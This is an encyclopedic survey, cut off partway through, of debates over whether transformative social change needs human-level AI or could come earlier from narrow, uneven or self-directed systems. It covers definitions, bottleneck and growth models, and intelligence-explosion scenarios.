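# Whether large social change needs human-level AI, or could come first from narrow or self-directed AI

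## What human-level, narrow, self-directed and brain-inspired AI mean

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable machines must become before they change society as deeply as farming or factories did. Some expect such change only once machines can match people at nearly all paid work. Others expect it earlier, from systems that excel in one field, have broad but uneven abilities, or act for long stretches without anyone checking each step. A related debate is whether AI that copies how the brain works could reach human level within about twenty years.

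Two imaginary machines illustrate the range from narrow to human-level AI. One is a car that drives better than any person but can do nothing else. The other is a machine that can do any job, including driving and repairing the car, keeping the accounts of the firm that owns it and arguing the firm's case in court. The most capable systems of 2026 lie somewhere between the two. Few people doubt that the second machine would change society, but there is disagreement about how close to it AI must get to cause large social change.

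### Three definitions of human-level AI

One way to define human-level AI is by its range of abilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Artificial intelligence* gives a strict definition, under which a system must match the average or typical person in each capacity separately. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, puts more weight on learning. It calls human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI), and requires that a system solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary surroundings and apply what it learns in one field to others. It then lists four possible tests, in what seemed at the time to be rising order of difficulty: passing for human in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree by attending classes, and doing economically important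 jobs.

The jobs test comes from a 2005 essay by Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, which the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, which is based on conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's sample list included physical jobs, such as dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides, as well as paralegals, programmers and financial examiners. As MIRI notes, Nilsson later refined the test to ask whether machines *could* do the jobs, whether or not employers had handed them over. Many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

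In a later email interview, Nilsson set the bar for human-level AI at doing around 80% of jobs as well as people do, or better. Whether an AI meets that bar can depend on whether we count job titles or workers. A trade with fifty practitioners counts as much as retail sales if we count titles, but hardly at all if we count workers.

The third definition, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote for an essay contest on AI forecasts, describes AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to the contest, set "human cost" at $25 an hour, including the cost of running the system, a share of the cost of training it, and a robot body where the job needs one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant the figure to be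 generous, since it was more than nine in ten of the world's workers earned. They also required that the systems be in use at scale. Cars that drive more safely than people would not count, and neither would a conversational machine as intelligent as a person if it needed outsized computing power.

The same machine can be at human level by one of these definitions and not by another. Suppose a system could do any intellectual work a person can, at a thousand dollars an hour. It is at human level by range of intellectual ability, but not by cost. On the employment test, it does well as a paralegal or proofreader and fails as a dishwasher, unless someone gives it a body. Now suppose a large collection of separate programs and robots, each good for a single occupation, together cover 80% of jobs cheaply. The collection passes the employment test, since Nilsson asked what machines can do and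 did not require one machine to do it all. It fails by range, because no part of it can take up unfamiliar work, and "nearly all" valuable tasks is probably a stricter standard than 80% of jobs.

"Human-level AI" usually means AI that is about as good as people at nearly all the intellectual work they do. Writers differ on whether the definition also covers cost and physical work, and forecasts that differ on these points are forecasts of different events.

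### Transformative AI

The definitions so far describe what a machine can do, and the price at which it can do it. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" to describe what follows from the machine instead: AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since this leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify:

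- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives the transition.
- AI could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- An AI technology could itself be the main driver, for instance in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The route through jobs is close to Nilsson's test, but it sets a lower threshold and adds a condition on cost. The other two routes are more permissive, because a system could qualify by doing well in a few fields while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky noted that neither version strictly implies the other. A system might meet the detailed description and still change history less than expected.

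Other writers use the term more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) collects four definitions, one of which covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, or intelligence far above human level. Because that definition is based on ability, a system could meet it without changing anything. The paper proposes three levels of change, of which only the highest matches the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy uses the term for change on that scale, and distinguishes this from ordinary talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

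Defining "transformative AI" by its effects leaves open whether transformation needs human-level AI. If the term meant human-level AI, the answer would be yes by definition. The similar phrase "transformative AGI" is easy to confuse with it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use that phrase for AI that meets the cost definition, so their estimate of a less than 1% chance by 2043 is not an estimate for transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. They expected "stunning advancements" within the same twenty years.

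### Narrow AI and uneven AI

Narrow AI handles one task or field, such as chess or the prediction of protein structures. Uneven AI handles a broad range of tasks, but is above human level at some and well below it at others. People often confuse the two because both fall short of human-level AI. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article by Musser, treats range and level of ability as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

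Experts have mistaken narrow skill for general intelligence before. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that building a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual endeavour, and in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. MIRI cites both predictions and notes that in 2013, some fifteen years after machines overtook the best players, general intelligence still seemed decades away. Similarly, an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a driverless car as a sign that general intelligence had arrived, but Google's engineers got theirs working partly by mapping almost every road in advance.

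MIRI also imagined a team joining the best narrow programs into one system, a "Kludge AI". It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI concedes that individual people have much the same profile, so unevenness alone cannot disqualify the machine. But the Kludge AI would lack the ability to use what it learned from one kind of problem to take on a new kind.

The frontier systems of 2026 are harder to classify. They respond to open-ended requests, including for tasks their makers never directly trained them to do, and can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. They are therefore general in range, but their level of ability varies a good deal from task to task. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. The researchers Musser interviewed disagree about that claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas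 of Google dates AGI to the arrival of language models, years earlier. Joscha Bach denies that current systems qualify, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the field of AGI research, finds that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster. Very little of the disagreement is about what the systems can do. These systems are uneven AI, which is neither narrow nor, on the stricter definitions, human-level.

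### Two senses of self-direction

Self-directed AI chooses its own steps toward a goal over many actions, without a person approving each one. Such a system is called an agent when it acts through software tools or machines. How self-directed a system is does not depend on how many kinds of tasks it can do or how well it does them. For example, a driverless car is self-directed but narrow, while a chatbot that answers one question and then waits is broad but hardly self-directed.

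The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, separates two meanings of "autonomy" that writers on AI often confuse. In the weak sense, used by engineers, a machine is autonomous if it can pick the right action in whatever situation it meets while serving a fixed purpose, such as getting from one place to another safely and efficiently. Philosophers use a stronger sense, which concerns ends rather than means and goes back to Kant's phrase about giving "oneself the law". An agent is autonomous in this sense if it decides for itself what to pursue, such as knowledge. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had already made a similar distinction between "executive" and "motivational" autonomy.

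According to Totschnig, most writers on long-term AI risk think a rational machine cannot have strong autonomy, because changing its final goal would be a poor way of achieving that goal. This view is somewhat reassuring, since it implies that a goal people specify correctly at the start will stay correct. Totschnig disagrees, arguing that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well revise its final goal. Totschnig claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone could build such a machine today.

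The line between means and ends is not always clear in real systems. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer-science reply to Totschnig, distinguishes goals in the ordinary sense from the fixed, measurable quantity that a program maximises. If a shopkeeper tells an agent to raise sales, and the agent decides that it must first undercut a rival, the shopkeeper chose the end but the agent chose the intermediate aim. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on measuring general AI, groups generating goals, tasks and sequences of actions under autonomy, which covers both senses. Much of the dispute over self-directed AI comes from this ambiguity, and people who say that machines already act on their own may be right even if machines with purposes of their own are, as others say, nowhere in sight.

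### Three kinds of brain-inspired AI

Brain-inspired AI bases its algorithms or hardware on findings about the brain. The label covers three projects that have little in common technically, so a forecast about one may not hold for the others.

In the most modest kind of brain-inspired AI, engineers take one idea about how the brain does something and write it into software. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015) records several candidates from Potter, a neuroengineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Researchers could record how people use their brains while driving and build those methods into cars. They could study the brain's delays, which evolution fitted to the timing of events in the real world and which help the brain learn. They could also investigate how people know at once that a face is unfamiliar, apparently without searching a database as a computer would.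 It can be hard to tell whether an idea came from biology. Rodney Brooks built robots whose legs responded directly to sensors and sent messages to one another, much like a nervous system, but Potter could not say how far neuroscience had inspired the design.

Neuromorphic chips compute with brief pulses, as nerve cells do. One use is in cameras that imitate the signals passing between the retina and the brain. This design changes the hardware, but it doesn't determine how intelligent the program running on it is.

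Whole brain emulation, the most literal of the three, means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer, so that the model behaves as the original would. In principle this requires an accurate account of the cells, their connections and how each cell responds, but no theory of intelligence. The OpenWorm project, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss, attempts something similar for a nematode worm with 302 nerve cells. Henry Markram's group in Lausanne was building realistic models of brain tissue piece by piece when Potter spoke to AI Impacts. Potter expected AI to keep borrowing elements from neuroscience as they were discovered, without waiting for a good understanding of the whole brain.

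Ordinary neural networks, on which nearly all current AI runs, are only loosely brain-inspired. Each unit in such a network multiplies its numerical inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on an output. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. The idea of many simple connected units came from the brain, but the training procedure came from calculus and statistics, and engineers keep a design because it performs well, whether or not the brain works that way. AI Impacts' notes describe these networks as statistical learning models with a biological inspiration. If that inspiration were enough to count as brain-inspired AI, the term would cover every large language model, and a forecast about brain-inspired AI would amount to a forecast about AI in general.

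### An early record of the dispute

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers a set of questions about AI and published their answers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the interviews and Kruel's standard email, which described the exercise as an informal interview for a community blog. The respondents included Nilsson, the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Nilsson's 80% figure comes from this exchange. Because Kruel chose whom to ask and some never replied, the series shows how particular researchers reasoned but is not a substitute for a survey of the field.

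In June 2011, in *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI*, Kruel, writing as XiXiDu (2011), asked Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, how likely it was that "a human level AI, respectively sub-human level AI" could modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours or days. Franklin answered "essentially zero", because a long period of development would have to come first. He did not distinguish between the two cases, so it is unclear whether he thought the difference mattered, and he asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were off the cuff. Another respondent, Peter Bentley of University College London, thought "human-level intelligence" was a largely meaningless phrase.

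By the latest version in Gyrodiot's collection, Kruel was asking about AI that is about as good as people, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. Kruel had in effect moved the threshold from matching people in general to matching them in the fields where it could matter most, because a machine good at these might help to build its successor.

Four positions that use these terms have since emerged. The first is that large social change will come only with human-level AI, because the work machines cannot do limits the value of the work they can do. The second is that uneven AI, or even narrow AI, is enough if it is strong in the fields that matter most. The third is that self-directed AI could have large effects while still below human level, because a system can do a great deal unsupervised without matching human intelligence. The fourth is that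 brain-inspired AI will not reach human level within two decades.

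## The case that large social change waits for human-level AI

Producing most goods and services takes a chain of tasks, and the slowest task limits the speed of the whole chain. Even if machines do most of the tasks very quickly, the tasks that people still do at their old speed limit production. A bottleneck is a task that AI cannot yet do and that holds back the whole process in this way. People who expect large social change only with human-level AI usually argue that, because of bottlenecks, the last few tasks machines learn will matter more than all the earlier ones, so the big effects will come once AI can do nearly everything.

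### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 hours to test a candidate drug, with 80 hours spent on reading, planning and analysis and 20 on handling samples at the bench. An AI system then does the desk work 100 times faster, cutting the 80 hours to 48 minutes. The bench work still takes 20 hours, so the whole test takes 20.8 hours and the laboratory is only 4.8 times faster.

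The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of work automated (s) | Speed-up if that share becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time at all |
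|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit |

The gain approaches k only as s nears 1. Making the AI faster at tasks it already does adds little. If the laboratory's AI became 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the overall speed-up would rise only from 4.8 to 5.0. Automating half of the remaining bench work would nearly double it. This limits uneven AI such as the frontier systems of 2026, which are far faster than people at some tasks and cannot do others. They have a large k but an s well below 1.

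In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. They imagine one that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes the writing 100 times faster but leaves construction unchanged, the economy may do no more than double, because more writing can't replace buildings. Construction becomes more expensive relative to writing and takes up a larger share of spending. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and it helps explain why televisions have become cheap while healthcare and education have not.

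The argument requires only that machines cover nearly all tasks, and a large enough collection of narrow programs and robots could do that without any one of them being general. The last tasks left to automate make this unlikely. Ramani and Wang describe a "long tail" of tasks that are missing from the training data, hard to put into words, or too risky to hand over. Building a separate program for each of these tasks is difficult if nobody can list them in advance.

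One objection is that a 4.8-fold gain would itself be historic. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and at that rate a 4.8-fold rise takes about eighty years. If it happened in twenty, growth would average 8% a year. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI requires only that AI can do the work that made up most full-time jobs, so AI that cheaply took over 80% of all work would easily qualify. But Nilsson's threshold for human-level AI was also about 80% of jobs, so someone who accepts it can agree that a fivefold gain is transformative and still maintain that it will not come before human-level AI. The objection is stronger against people who define human-level AI as matching humans at everything.

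### Weak links in economic growth

Economists often call bottlenecks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Improving the rest of the shuttle would not have helped. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to computers. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide which hypothesis to test.

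How much a weak link matters depends on how well one task can make up for another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At σ = 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume σ = 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes. They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. If nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

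(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ = 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as the earlier one with an infinite k. The gain is smaller at lower values of σ.

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinite, free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 1/2, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, and assume it accounts for a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by just under a fifth, or about nine years of ordinary growth. If this is right, even human-level AI would not transform the economy if it did only cognitive work, and the bottleneck argument implies that a transformation would also require human-level robots.

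The figure is so low partly because the calculation assumes that workers stay in their current tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let workers and other resources move to the tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 90% of tasks and σ is 1/2. Output rises tenfold if workers stay where they are, and a hundredfold if they move, because each remaining task then has ten times as many workers. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the increases are 2.7-fold and 27-fold. In the laboratory, moving workers would mean that the people who used to read and plan do bench work instead.

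This is the most important reply to the simple formula, because firms do reorganise around whatever their machines can do. It is limited, though, because the model treats all resources as interchangeable, and a redundant analyst may make a poor technician. Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that assuming infinite productivity exaggerates the gain. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

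Erdil and Besiroglu also disagree with Jones and Tonetti about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu think that only a σ below about 1/3 would prevent massive gains, and they consider this implausibly low because studies of how well machines substitute for workers find values between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti's value is 0.3, just below that threshold. The studies do not settle the disagreement, because they measure substitution between machines and workers in general, not substitution between tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the two differ as soon as firms can choose which tasks to automate.

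Their best evidence is historical. Jones and Tonetti estimated that if American firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never automated another task, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks rather than improving them at old ones, as the bottleneck argument would predict. The figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they themselves call a "heroic measurement". With σ at 0.1, the loss falls to 57%.

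### Why full automation differs from nearly full automation

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more people. As long as some essential tasks need people, the slow growth of human labour limits growth in the rest of the economy. Once machines can do every task, the economy can reinvest its output in more machines, which produce more output to reinvest. In growth models, the last step of automation therefore has a different kind of effect from the earlier ones.

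Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the hardware to replace one worker might cost about $15,000, if software could match the efficiency of the human brain. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year, even without other new technology. They call growth this fast explosive. The result depends heavily on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows well. If the true figure is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware keeps getting cheaper. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

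*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) presents another model with a similar threshold, in which growth becomes explosive once automation has gone far enough in both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti simulated the transition. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in figures Jones presented in 2026, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so by that point the model no longer describes a real economy. But if people must always do 3% of tasks, income never becomes infinite in either version, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

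In the slower version, the path with full automation and the path without it look the same for the next 75 years, so we could learn little from modest growth during that time about which path we were on. Change could also be sudden even if automation is gradual. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end, as the last bottlenecks disappeared.

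Several critics think these models leave out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a new idea in Jones and Tonetti's model improves the whole range of tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever is holding them back, since the rewards are greatest there. Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of labour that can grow quickly, and letting people and machines share a task, so that better machines make people more productive even at the weak links. These changes are plausible, but Coey does not build a model that includes them and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

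*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor, accepts the main premise of the bottleneck argument but disputes the dates. In the blogger's account, growth takes off because machines reach human level at physical as well as intellectual work, and weak links will matter much less once they are no longer human labour. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, list tasks they think people will go on doing for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

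Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. If so, faster AI progress alone will not make their forecasts converge.

GDP is also an incomplete measure of social change. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, agrees that growth will be modest for a decade or two. But it suggests that AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that this could matter more than economic growth. Most people would call that a large social change, even if GDP grew at 2% throughout.

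### Hard problems and slow adoption

In 2023 Ramani and Wang argued that physical skill is likely to stay a weak link. Robots still struggled to tie shoelaces while language models were advancing quickly, and housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all depend on physical work. They also stressed knowledge that nobody has written down. A detailed recipe and a well-equipped kitchen do not make a novice a good cook, and an AI trained on text has little more than written instructions to work from.

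Later developments have weakened some of their other technical doubts. They cited a judgement that using ten times more computing power for training was impractical, and thought it significant that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time. By September 2026 researchers were discussing the weaknesses of GPT-6. They also worried about a shortage of good text, but developers have partly got around it in mathematics and programming by letting models generate attempts and learn from which ones succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. It helps much less in dealing with a confused patient, or in biology, where feedback is slow and costly.

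Even when AI can do a task, people may go on doing it for years. Ramani and Wang observe that London Underground drivers earned close to twice the national median, although the technology to replace them wholly or partly had existed for decades. Regulation and complicated physical processes slow down housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up over a third of US GDP. In the formula, law and custom can keep s low no matter what the machines can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is probably the best-known statement of the view that adoption, rather than capability, sets the pace of change.

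Electricity is the most common precedent. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quoted the historian Paul David's description of the electric factory as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data only years or decades later, after businesses had changed how they worked.

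Jobs can also outlast the automation of their best-known task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work. If machines do three-quarters of the tasks in a job, the remaining quarter can become more valuable, and wages can rise.

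These cases show that adoption is slow, but they are weaker evidence that it must wait for human-level AI. Electric motors couldn't do everything a worker did, yet they transformed factories once owners had rearranged the factories around them. AI may also spread faster than motors did, since a firm can start using new software without putting up a new building. The incentives to adopt AI could also overwhelm the barriers. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that from the 1780s to the 1840s, England forbade skilled workers to emigrate and restricted the export of machinery. Workers left illegally, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints, until Parliament gave up and repealed the laws.

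Slow adoption would delay the effects of both human-level and uneven AI. A hospital that takes ten years to approve a program for reading scans may take just as long to approve an artificial doctor. So the adoption argument is mainly about when change will come, and it gives much weaker support than the bottleneck argument to the claim that large social change requires human-level AI.

### Little change, then a great deal

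The bottleneck argument is usually used to argue for patience, but it also allows for sudden change. In this scenario, AI has modest effects for years because people remain the bottleneck almost everywhere. Then it becomes able to automate AI research and improves itself very quickly, and within months or a few years machines can do everything. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls this the "silent intelligence explosion". The most advanced AI would arrive in a world much like today's, where governments and companies had little practice dealing with it.

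For this to happen, AI research must have fewer bottlenecks than other work. There are good reasons to think it does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the work is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies know their own workflows better than they know anyone else's. Better software can also be used immediately in the research that produced it, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. The improved systems then amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which improves the systems again.

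The formula shows why an outsider might notice very little in the early stages of automation. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that is also the share of working time, and if the AI took no time at all, the whole process would run about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would run ten times as fast. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 90% in a little over a year.

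Whether the process would then speed up or slow down depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists use a number, r, to express the balance between this growing difficulty and the growing workforce. If r is above 1, the added workers more than make up for the difficulty and progress speeds up, while if it is below 1, each round of improvement is weaker than the last. The historical estimates that Chan and colleagues cite put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

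"No other bottleneck" is a large assumption, which Chan and colleagues take seriously. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and it is unclear whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, however capable the people or machines designing it. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones. Ten times as many researchers does not mean ten times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this last objection. In 2023, Ramani and Wang made the more general objection that many of the obstacles to automating the economy are also obstacles to automating AI research.

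In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with bottlenecks and find that these need not prevent explosive growth if automation moves fast enough. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This happens because advances in one field of research help the others, and the extra output pays for more research. Bottlenecks slow growth in both this model and the weak-links models, but the models differ on whether fast enough automation can overcome them. No one has yet observed an economy where this could be tested.

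Another argument for a late jump concerns what AI can do rather than economics. Most tasks may draw on the same few underlying abilities, such as learning from what other people have already worked out. If so, AI would be bad at nearly everything until those abilities approached human level, and soon afterwards good at nearly everything. The systems of 2026 fit this argument poorly, because they have become very good at some difficult tasks while remaining poor at others that people find easy.

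Forethought doubts that the intelligence explosion would be silent. Technologies seldom improve in a single leap, so AI somewhat below human level should already be able to change a good deal. Current systems seem close to that point, and people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. Forethought describes two other paths. In one, increasingly capable AI speeds up growth and research across many sectors before any intelligence explosion. In the other, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions together, which might leave them better prepared or more misled when human-level AI arrives.

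Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. To make an economy much richer, machines have to improve almost every step of production, and an AI that is superhuman only at software could not wire a house. But a criminal could use the same AI to do enormous damage by attacking the financial system.

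## The case that uneven or narrow AI is enough

People who expect large social change before human-level AI often question whether human-level ability is the right threshold. The bottleneck argument compares machines with everything people do, but a technology can change society without doing all of it. Steam engines did so while performing only a small part of a labourer's work.

### Does intelligence come in levels?

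In Alexander Kruel's interviews, several researchers objected to the phrase "human-level". Pat Hayes, an AI researcher, thought intelligence had too many aspects to measure on one scale. Machines had long been superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and Hayes suggested that "non-human" was the better word. If "human-level" meant a convincing copy of a person, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*, Hayes expected that nobody would ever build one, because it would be nearly impossible and of little use when there are already plenty of people. A self-driving car would not be an artificial human, but it could drive far better than any person because its attention would not lapse.

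Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona drew a similar lesson from sixty years of AI research: "generality is hard, specialization is easy." Scientists specialise too, so Cohen thought a narrow area of science would be easier for a machine than the common sense a robot needs to help around the house. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, held that machines develop to enhance and complement human abilities, and that overtaking people at some task is a side effect.

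These answers count against a single threshold, but they do not show that large changes will come before human-level AI. Someone can deny that intelligence has levels and still expect AI to have rather little effect. Hayes considered the risks of AI negligible and its progress slow. Gacs thought jokes about stupid machines would not go out of date for at least 80 years. Cohen believed that specialist assistants could not improve much until researchers solved general problems such as understanding language.

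In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take the objection further and argue that people are not general either. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival and left them poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, yet he would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write. If people can achieve so much despite being specialised, AI should not need to be general to be powerful.

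Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, and we still wouldn't know how much of people's actual ability a machine would need to change society.

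The case for specialized AI rests more on efficiency. A system with a fixed amount of computing power can do better at one task if it doesn't also have to learn a thousand others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made large gains because its designers built and trained it for that purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be handled by separate AI systems.

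Goldfeder and colleagues support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. This support is weaker than it sounds, because most possible problems contain no pattern to learn. Real tasks have a good deal in common, and practice at one can help with another, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. They also note that some large models send each input to specialised parts of the same network, so a system can handle a broad range of tasks using specialised parts.

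In place of AGI, the paper proposes a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. The paper supports the view that specialised systems can be very useful, but the system it proposes is a higher bar than human-level AI and would probably not arrive early.

### Three levels of transformative change

Whether specialised systems could transform society depends on how much change counts as transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels. All three require the change to be practically irreversible, meaning no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Electricity meets this condition because people now depend on it so heavily that removing it would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

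| Level | Change required | Historical example | How AI might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one field or sector | Nuclear weapons, in warfare | Mass surveillance; swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Change in most important aspects of life, typically with higher productivity across the economy | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Computers that people control by ordinary language; automated decision-making |
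| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically relevant tasks; much faster science |

A technology qualifies by its potential, so AI could earn one of these labels before it had changed anything.

The lowest level does not require human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the AI of their day might reach it without further technical advances, if governments used that AI widely enough. They also expected the middle level to come well before human-level AI.

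The highest level, which is what Karnofsky means by "transformative AI", is harder to reach with limited machines. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it could happen without fully human-level intelligence, perhaps through many separate services that together do most of the work in the economy. But together those services would come close to passing Nilsson's employment test for human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think it could happen through faster science, which avoids this problem if a few scientific abilities are enough.

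No single invention clearly caused the industrial revolution, and economic historians disagree about how much credit even the steam engine deserves. Clusters of technologies seem to have produced change on that scale. AI may be such a cluster, since it includes language processing, vision and robot learning, so the comparison with the industrial revolution is more plausible for AI as a whole than for any one narrow program.

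### Many services instead of one general system

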